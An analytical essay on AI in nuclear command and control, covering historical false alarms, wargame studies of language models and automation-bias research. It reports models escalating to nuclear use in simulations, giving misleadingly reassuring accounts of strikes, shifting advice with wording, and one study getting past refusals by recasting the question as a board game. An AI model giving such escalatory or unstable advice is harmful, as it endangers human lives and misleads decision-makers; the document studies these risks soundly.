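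SAC had bomber crews start their engines within two minutes, as it did for any warning, so that the aircraft could escape if the attack was real. The president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet sent by Brzezinski (1980). Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors were detecting nothing, the posts had different numbers, and the numbers did not follow any sequence an attack would produce.

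The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But standing procedures required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post whenever such a conference was called, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. If software had carried out more of the procedure, more steps could have followed before anyone intervened.

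The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the false indication within two or three minutes. These figures can both be true, because confirming the error and standing everyone down took much longer than recognising it.

Engineers installed a program to catch the error if it recurred, and ran the computers in the same configuration to find the cause. On 6 June the fault came back, the program didn't identify it immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again. Investigators eventually blamed a 46-cent chip. But Brown told Carter that July that NORAD couldn't make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

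A classifier working on sensor data could not have prevented these alarms, because the error entered after that data had been processed. A classifier that read the corrupted messages might have accepted them, especially if its training data contained no faults of this kind. Simple checks were more useful. NORAD added software to check whether messages changed on their way out, gave its staff a display of outgoing messages, and stopped testing the links with a mock attack warning. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

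### How close did the alarms of 1979 and 1980 come to war?

Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's National Security Council staff, wrote in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. June fits the story better, because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington and the screens jumped from hundreds of missiles to more than 2,000. But neither Brown's memo nor the White House fact sheet on the June alarm mentions such a call, so the story depends on Gates's report of what Brzezinski told him.

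Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980. They pointed out that starting bomber engines only protects the aircraft, and that an attack requires many more decisions. But in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are partly about different things, because a force can react too early without launching a weapon. The senators' account of the risk of a launch is more convincing, because officers had several independent reasons to doubt the alarm and it never reached the president's conference.

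The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly to the false alarm if political tension had been higher, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. During such a test, the sensors would have detected real launches, and the false numbers would have looked less obviously wrong.

Even measures that only protect aircraft can frighten the other side. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and start their own. An official could only hope that the Soviet system had similar safeguards. Two states with automated systems could escalate much faster if each treated the other's precautions as a sign of attack.

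Repeated false alarms could also lead officers to ignore a real one, which Brown was determined to prevent. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who had handled stray data so well could have dealt with a genuine attack that began with stray data. An enemy could try to exploit this by causing false alarms until the staff or the software learned to discount them.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

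On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre, had to tell his superiors what the warning meant. Investigators later traced the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Orlando, as quoted by RTVI, writes that Petrov did nothing, and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the alarm. In later interviews, Petrov said that he did report it to his superiors, but told them it was false. He was not certain of this at the time. Much of what is public about that night comes from him, and no Soviet log comparable to the American memos on the 1979 and 1980 false alarms has been declassified.

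The evidence does not support the claim that a launch would almost certainly have followed. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. According to General Korobushin, Soviet procedure was for radar to confirm a satellite warning with about 14 minutes left, and there were no missiles for radar to detect. But Soviet leaders feared an American first strike that autumn, and nobody can know how they would have treated a warning that their own duty officer endorsed. Petrov probably removed a serious danger early, but other people and sensors could still have kept the alarm from leading to war.

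His best-known reason for doubt was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars hadn't confirmed the attack. Bayes' rule shows how strong the first reason could be. In the invented example, a single-sensor alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, and most false alarms show only a few, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

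Petrov judged that a warning of five missiles was probably false because he expected a real American attack to be much larger. A program could apply the same rule only if its designers had thought of it, and the rule would be dangerous against an enemy who began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin fear that kind of attack. As cheaper and stealthier weapons make a small opening strike more plausible, a warning of only five missiles becomes weaker evidence of a false alarm.

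A modern classifier might well have recognised the sunlight if engineers had trained it on a year or more of images from the same satellites, including the same season and angle of the sun. With less training data, it could have repeated the error with high confidence. Several algorithms analysing the same reflection might all have made that error, whereas a satellite at another angle, or a radar, would have been much less likely to do so.

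### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Scientists had launched it from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Its size and path resembled those of an American submarine missile. Such a missile could have begun an attack, because an explosion high above the radars might blind them.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the Russian counterpart of the American nuclear football, for the first time. By the time the rocket came down in the Arctic near Spitsbergen, Russian officers had tracked it long enough to see that it was not heading for Russia.

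Yeltsin's remark supports the claim that he activated the briefcase, but not that he was minutes away from launching a retaliatory strike, as popular accounts often say. A warning system should open a line to advisers when officers can't rule out an attack, and a single missile would have been as odd a way to start a war as the five reported in Petrov's false alarm. The Russian government hasn't released records that would show what Yeltsin's advisers told him or how seriously he considered a response.

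A better classifier might have distinguished the research rocket from a submarine missile by its speed and the timing of its stages, if its training data included similar rockets. But the radar had correctly detected a rocket, and the crews lacked information from outside the sensor. Norway had notified Russia and other countries of the planned 1995 launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. A fixed-rule program could have matched the rocket to the notice almost at once, if someone had entered it.

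## Would machine advice improve a leader's decision?

Software could have given the Russian radar crews the one fact they lacked in 1995. Advice on how to respond to an attack is much harder to check, because there is no record of past nuclear decisions with the right answers marked. Such advice might point out an option the staff had overlooked, but it might also make a poor option look well founded.

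Researchers have mostly studied the advice and its users separately. Some have put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises to see what they tend to choose. Others have measured how often people accept wrong advice from a machine or reject correct advice. None of the experiments described here compared a human leader's decisions in a nuclear crisis with and without a model's advice, so any answer has to combine the two kinds of evidence.

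### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran wargames with five off-the-shelf models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

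Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash took turns playing the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the crisis, including how honest its opponent had been.
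2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different. There were 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and adjusted the balance of territory. The side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained ground, roughly in proportion to the gap.

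A side won outright once it was far enough ahead. Otherwise the game ended after 40 turns or at a deadline set by the scenario.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which here meant limited strikes on military targets. In 76 per cent, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic strike on major cities. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games, counting a game the model played against itself as two.

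| Model | Used tactical weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their starting positions, accounted for 6.9 per cent of all moves. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves, which include threats as well as strikes.

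### Why did the models escalate?

Some of the escalation came from the rules, which let a model gain territory by escalating further than its opponent. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score included no penalty for civilian deaths. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon to win a border dispute would have much more to lose.

The briefings also pushed the models towards nuclear use. Gemini was the only model to deliberately choose an all-out attack, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. Its briefing said that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate", and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The choice is therefore weak evidence that Gemini would recommend such an attack in other circumstances. It is still worrying, because a real briefing could be wrong in the same way, as the KGB's warnings were in the early 1980s, and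 an adviser that accepted the premise would not correct the mistake.

GPT-5.2 reached an all-out attack twice. Both times it had chosen a lower level of nuclear escalation, and a simulated accident raised it. Payne's simulation gave any nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate a crisis. The objection clearly applies to two of the three all-out attacks. It is harder to judge how much tactical nuclear use the accidents caused, since they happened in 86 per cent of games and could turn a threat into a strike.

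GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also included threats to the government's survival. But any decision to launch on warning has a deadline, and a model that seems cautious when there is plenty of time may not stay cautious when told that missiles will land in 12 minutes. Developers would therefore need to test a model under time pressure before anyone relied on its advice.

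The games also tested prediction, since Hays suggests using software to simulate an adversary's reactions. Payne scored actions on a scale of up to 1,000, which the models couldn't see. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's move 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. Between 6 and 11 per cent of predictions were at least 200 points too low. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out and predicted a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign that turn. The models were predicting other models, however, so the scores don't show how well they would predict a Russian president.

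### Asking for one decision

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used multiple-choice questions instead of games. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crisis escalation. In those 76, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers, including answers to questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

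Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

These figures look far lower than Payne's, but Payne's are per game, and each game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 moves across both sides. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. To reach 95 per cent, the chance per move would have to be about 9 per cent. The rules, the briefings and the choice of models could all have contributed to the remaining difference. Even if each answer had only a low chance of recommending nuclear use, a government that consulted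 a model repeatedly during a crisis would be more likely to receive that advice at least once.

The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time, an officer who asks once may get that advice and have no way of knowing that it is unusual. An officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting it at least once.

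Changing the country the model advised had a larger effect. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias, and some answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option raised the rate by up to 8.3 percentage points, but the increase was statistically significant for only three models.

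*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to an invented country on the last move of a board game. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and launching guaranteed victory. The instructions told the models that their leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the prompt's language, including when their side was already winning.

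Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to wording. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When Touchent added a sentence to the English prompt telling the model to write all its analysis in English, the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. When the added sentence specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are too large to be chance. The game position was identical each time, so one sentence about how to present the analysis changed the recommendation. A staff officer could add such a sentence without realising that it affected the advice.

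Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent framed the test as a board game. A leader might therefore get a refusal or a recommendation depending on how someone described the problem.

### What can these simulations show?

War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a crisis game that at first produced almost the opposite result from Payne's. AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and they could describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again in the second version, which gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only in the third version, when the side with the extra weapons also had orders to settle the dispute on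 its own terms.

| Study | What the models decided | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Repeated moves against another model | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model |
| Touchent | One final move, with no possible retaliation | From 0 to 100% of runs, depending on the model, scenario and language |
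| War on the Rocks | Repeated moves in their own words | Demonstrations only, until one side had orders to win the dispute |

The game's designers suggest that the objective, rather than anything built into the model, may cause the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge they can't tell whether their result differs from Payne's because of the objectives or because of the free choice of moves.

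*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been published on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts in private, and what they say there never reaches the training data.

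These explanations call for different remedies. If objectives cause most of the escalation, officials could reduce it by writing better instructions. If the training texts cause most of it, developers would have to change the models, and careful instructions might fail in an unfamiliar crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for the easier remedy, reporting promising results from simple interventions to control escalation, though in only one model.

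Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models give data about models, not about human leaders. This is a strong objection to using such games to predict a war between people, but it matters less here because the question is how a machine adviser would behave. The bigger problem is that hardly anyone has compared the models with people. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so nobody can tell whether recommending nuclear options in 23 per cent of answers is reckless or close to what a general would do. Their questions also left out options that a good adviser might want, such as asking for more information. When they repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers.

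Running a model a thousand times can measure its tendencies precisely but can't show whether they are sound. A model can also be consistent without being cautious. In Scale AI's NDM Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also the one that most often recommended using nuclear weapons. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against treating the results as a ranking of which models are fit to give nuclear advice.

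The simulations show that the advice depends heavily on the model, the objective and the wording, and that asking the same question again can produce a different answer. They don't establish that models would give worse advice than people. Because they tested general-purpose language models, they also reveal little about narrower software that displays which forces have survived or checks a track against a list of announced launches.

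### How people respond to a machine's advice

People can make bad decisions by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both errors in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected people's responses.

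In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training.

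The comparison below covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The practice scores come from earlier rounds without time pressure.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
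| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the machine. They were also much better at the task, while the public's practice score was close to chance. But the difference in these errors remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. Military training may explain it, but the study can't prove this because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

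The 45.1 per cent in the last row probably greatly overstates distrust of algorithms, which is how Kahn and colleagues interpret it. The figure is a share of 1,592 rounds, and the design would produce about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice for the public (702 people, five rounds each, four of the nine conditions). The count therefore seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer and gave them no reason to switch. People do sometimes reject good advice, but this experiment does not show that they do so nearly half the time.

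The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in training. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group, so a leader who relied too much on software might also rely too much on a confident general.

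The experiment did not cover cases in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Such errors matter for nuclear warning, since an officer is unlikely to investigate a missile that a filter has hidden.

### Why a good machine is hard to overrule

In ordinary work, deferring to an accurate machine is sensible. Suppose an officer is right 77 per cent of the time, as the cadets were in practice, and a machine is right 99 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common, the machine will be right in about 97 per cent of their disagreements, so an officer who always defers to it will make fewer mistakes than one who doesn't.

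Deferring to the software then becomes a habit. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Warning officers could spend years watching software classify missile launches correctly, then have to question it when it reported a nuclear attack.

Military accidents show that people can make either error, but the evidence about the machine's part is often weaker than popular accounts suggest. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, summarising a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, says that Patriot batteries had misidentified both aircraft. Another American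 fighter bombed a Patriot radar that was tracking it by mistake. The batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches the 18 per cent given by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

US Central Command investigated the Tornado shooting and blamed the aircraft's faulty transponder, which answers friend-or-foe signals, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. It concluded that the crew that fired on the Tornado had followed procedure and believed they were acting in self-defence. CNAS (2017), a Washington research group, attributes the two shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

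These findings do not establish that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado ignored evidence that the machine was wrong. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was missing, so even a careful crew would have had less to check the Patriot's classification against. The case is therefore more useful as a warning about how human checks are designed. Requiring a person to approve each launch achieves little if the person has no other source of information and the procedure is to fire.

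People can also err by rejecting correct information from a machine, as happened in 1988 when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which compares Army and Navy air defence, reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A rule that people should overrule the machine whenever they feel unsure would not have saved the airliner. The paper argues that training, design and procedures can all reduce automation bias.

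### What could a president check in a few minutes?

A president in an emergency conference learns almost everything he knows about the attack from the officers and screens in front of him. The officers may be able to check the sensor data directly, as some of them could in 1979 and 1980. A machine adviser would weaken this protection if it prepared the display, the officers' briefing and the recommendation from the same data, because the three would match even if the data were wrong.

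Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. The label "exercise" gets lost along the way. The officer at the end receives three consistent documents, all based on the same invented strike.

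In the aircraft experiment, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. A duty officer could likewise record a judgement from the sensor data before seeing the machine's assessment, and the president could hear both. This precaution would take seconds and would make any disagreement visible. It would help only if the officer had the skill and the data to do better than guess.

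Questioning the machine is difficult. A language model will readily explain its recommendation, but Touchent points out that it generates its reasoning and its decision together, so the reasoning may not be what caused the decision. The model's wording can also be falsely reassuring. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described several nuclear strikes on an enemy's forces as "controlled" and "strictly limited", and a simulated accident then turned them into an all-out attack.

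According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best designs make users examine the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A president would therefore learn more by asking which sensors had detected the missiles than by asking for the software's confidence level. It would also help to ask what evidence would change the recommendation. If that evidence is a radar report due in three minutes, the president has a specific reason to wait.

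Staff could test the model in advance by running it many times on practice crises, changing the order of the options, rewording the prompt, and adding or removing a deadline. If the advice switched between waiting and threatening a nuclear strike, they would know not to present a single answer as the model's advice. In a real crisis, software could repeat the question within seconds and show how the answers were divided. A split would show the president that the model's recommendation was unstable, but not which option to choose.

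Faster analysis helps only if the president can use the time it saves to think. In conventional war, militaries have used much of that time to act faster. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven, an American targeting system, let a team of 20 match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces strike thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders may still have considered each target properly, but the system's main benefit was speed.

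In a nuclear warning, the missiles' arrival sets the deadline. If software shortened the briefing by two minutes, the president would have two more minutes to think, provided that nobody moved the decision earlier. But advisers might press for an early order because the recommendation came early. That pressure would be easier to resist if a clock showed how long the president could wait and still get an order to the silos in time, and when the next sensor report was due.

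Whoever checks the advice also needs permission to disagree with it and practice in doing so. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation's procedures can instruct operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, in which case the organisation is at fault, not the operator. Since a good system will seldom be wrong in daily use, exercises would have to include convincing advice that is wrong. They would also have to include correct advice that seems implausible, so that officers don't just learn to refuse.

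## Should machine decision support sit anywhere in the chain?

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks only a person should order a launch. They disagree about how much of the work before that order a machine should do. It could do none of it, do only support tasks that people can check without time pressure, handle warning and assessment but make no recommendations, or do everything except decide whether to launch.

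### Who draws the line where?

Few experts defend keeping AI out altogether. The closest view comes from a February 2025 workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Some participants who had worked in government said that people are unwilling to take risks with NC3, and assumed that most people would therefore expect AI to do more harm than good there. But participants broadly agreed that AI could help with maintenance at little risk.

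A complete ban would be hard to define. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that staff in nuclear commands almost certainly write reports with software that suggests the next word, a use of AI that nobody objects to. The workshop counted fixed-rule programs as AI, and by that definition the American warning system has used AI for decades. Yet Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The two accounts probably differ because they use different definitions of AI.

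A ban would at least spare officials from having to enforce limits on which tasks in the chain machines may do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a later roundtable, warns of "function creep", in which a tool introduced for a minor task gradually takes on more sensitive ones. Rather than a ban, the report suggests new tests and authorisation before a tool is used for a different task.

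Lin gives the fullest reasons for starting with tasks that people can check. An application is less risky, in this view, the more of these conditions it meets:

- Mistakes do little harm.
- Companies are already pursuing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Engineers can test the output against a clear ground truth.
- The rest of the system still works if the AI fails.
- Someone can limit the damage from a failure.

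Software that predicts when a radar part will wear out can meet all six. An engineer has days to inspect the part and can find out whether the prediction was right. Software that recommends a response to an attack in progress meets hardly any. A program that filters missile tracks falls in between, because engineers can test it on real launches, but operators have only minutes to notice a mistake.

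Lin warns that the conditions have no common scale, so officials should weigh them together instead of calculating a score. Even counting how many are met could mislead, since an application might meet five of the six and still be a bad idea because one mistake would be catastrophic. The workshop reached a similar but less detailed view. Its presenters worried less about output that people can validate without time pressure than about output meant to support a rapid decision.

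Nathan Orlando would allow AI to analyse data and intelligence and make systems more reliable, but not to make launch decisions. According to RTVI's summary, Orlando argues that a machine has no moral limits or intuitive grasp of consequences, whereas human doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable. Some of the evidence is dated, such as GPT-4's inability to explain its own reasoning, but the argument about fear and conscience doesn't depend on that evidence, because a more capable model would still have nothing to lose in a nuclear war.

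Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability at the Pentagon's Joint Staff, is also more comfortable with using AI for warning than for advice. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Long suggests AI could combine sensor data with records of past launches and intelligence on an enemy's readiness. Long expects the added risk of a false alarm to be modest compared with the risk in today's partly automated system, but gives no figures.

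Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives the most permissive answer. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants AI to predict how an adversary would react and to compare strike options, including nuclear ones. Commanders would treat the result as one input among several, and people would choose the targets and the course of action. Hays also accepts decision support, but with stricter conditions, and reports that most analysts would limit AI to helping people and give it no part in launch authority or strategic decisions.

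Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they still insisted on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. An older report, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, called for a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until people understood the technology better. It expected each state's other uses of AI to depend on its needs, its abilities and the risk it would accept. Lowther and McGiffin go further than any of these authors, since their automatic mode would act without a new decision by the president.

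The table compares four views by task. The workshop column gives the general view of the participants, who did not vote.

| Task | Lin | 2025 workshop | Long | Hays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lower risk | Little risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Planning and targeting | Lower risk if people have time to review | Higher risk | Less risky | Medium risk |
| Warning and assessment | May help, but could mistake an exercise for an attack | Low risk for fixed-rule programs | Modest risk | High risk if an opaque model drives launch on warning |
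| Recommending a response | Riskier | Higher risk | Risk grows as the software does more | High risk if leaders defer to it in a fast crisis |
| Routing orders | Not rated | Useful, but riskier with generative AI | Lower risk | Medium risk |
| Deciding to launch | "Absurd" | Off limits | Extreme risk | High risk |

The clearest disagreement is about planning, and much of it comes from the word's two meanings. Workshop participants were thinking of war plans, which depend on guesses about an enemy's abilities and likely threats. Long was thinking partly of satellite images, which are so numerous that American analysts already use machine learning to sort them. Long argues that this sorting may help prevent targeting errors like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A single rule for "planning" would treat sorting images and predicting Chinese strategy alike.

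### Can a machine inform a decision without shaping it?

Anyone who would allow AI in warning but not in recommendations assumes that officials can keep the two apart. Jon Wolfsthal, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' work on global risks, doubts that this is simple. In a paper for the federation's workshop, he imagines a green box on a screen with the words "missile fueling identified", and a flashing red one with "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image. Software that showed one message instead of the other could change what a president did next without recommending anything.

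Human advisers also choose their words, sometimes badly. But Wolfsthal argues that Congress often confirms these officials or approves their promotions, which makes them part of the country's checks and balances. A program has no comparable standing. This argument is about accountability, so it would hold even if the program gave better advice.

Long shows how gradually a source of information could become an adviser. American presidents already have a decision aid, a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. A digital version could develop in steps:

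1. A tablet shows the same pages.
2. Three-dimensional displays replace the diagrams.
3. Links lead to other databases.
4. The software offers information that the president's searches suggest he wants.
5. The software recommends courses of action, with arguments for and against each.

Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk. The change at the fourth step is easy to overlook because the software could narrow a president's choices before it recommends anything. If he searched for Russian bases far from cities, for example, it might offer more and more detail on limited strikes and nothing on the case for waiting.

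Lin's objection concerns the whole chain. Software could process the sensor data, assess the attack and send the president a confident recommendation. A person would still be "in the loop" because the president decides, but all of the president's information would have come through the software. Lin therefore prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least prompt officials to ask what the person is supposed to contribute. Lin lists wisdom, compassion and mercy among those contributions, and adds that people who don't fear nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to decide on it.

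Shanahan considers systems earlier in the chain that nobody counts as part of NC3. An image-recognition program might label trucks at a Russian base as missile launchers. An analyst might then use a language model to summarise a week of such reports, and the summary might enter an intelligence assessment that a general reads before advising the president. Neither the general nor the president would necessarily know that AI had been used. A rule that kept AI out of the president's conference would not prevent this.

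Shanahan wants disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. He also wants military and intelligence leaders to study how errors could spread through connected systems. He judged the language models of 2025 too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Newer models are more capable, but his case for disclosure still applies, because a leader can't question a machine's contribution without knowing about it. He doesn't want to halt adoption, and he expects AI to be very useful in warhead design and weapon safety.

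Peters relies on commanders to give the machine's advice appropriate weight. In his example, the United States is considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan Island. A model predicts a 68 per cent chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, and a 20 per cent chance that it would do nothing. It also predicts a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii.

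The way a forecast is displayed matters even when the advice is only one input. In an invented example, a commander could read that there is an 88 per cent chance of no nuclear response, or that there is a 12 per cent chance of nuclear war. Both statements are accurate, but the second is much more alarming. Peters argues that if models can predict an adversary better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". That condition is hard to establish because there have been too few nuclear crises to check such percentages against.

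Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that commanders under pressure will receive a menu of responses that leaves out more creative solutions. Hays proposes a partial remedy in which the screen would show the trade-offs between several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, instead of a yes-or-no choice, to give leaders a reason to stop and think. This would make waiting more visible as an option, but someone would still have to decide which courses the software displayed.

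### Would better warning lead to more deliberation?

Horowitz sees a plausible case on both sides. If software recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time and might rely less on quick, intuitive judgements under pressure. They would also be less likely to act hastily on a false warning. But AI could speed up conventional war so much that a government feared losing before it could make a reasoned nuclear decision. It might then adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance.

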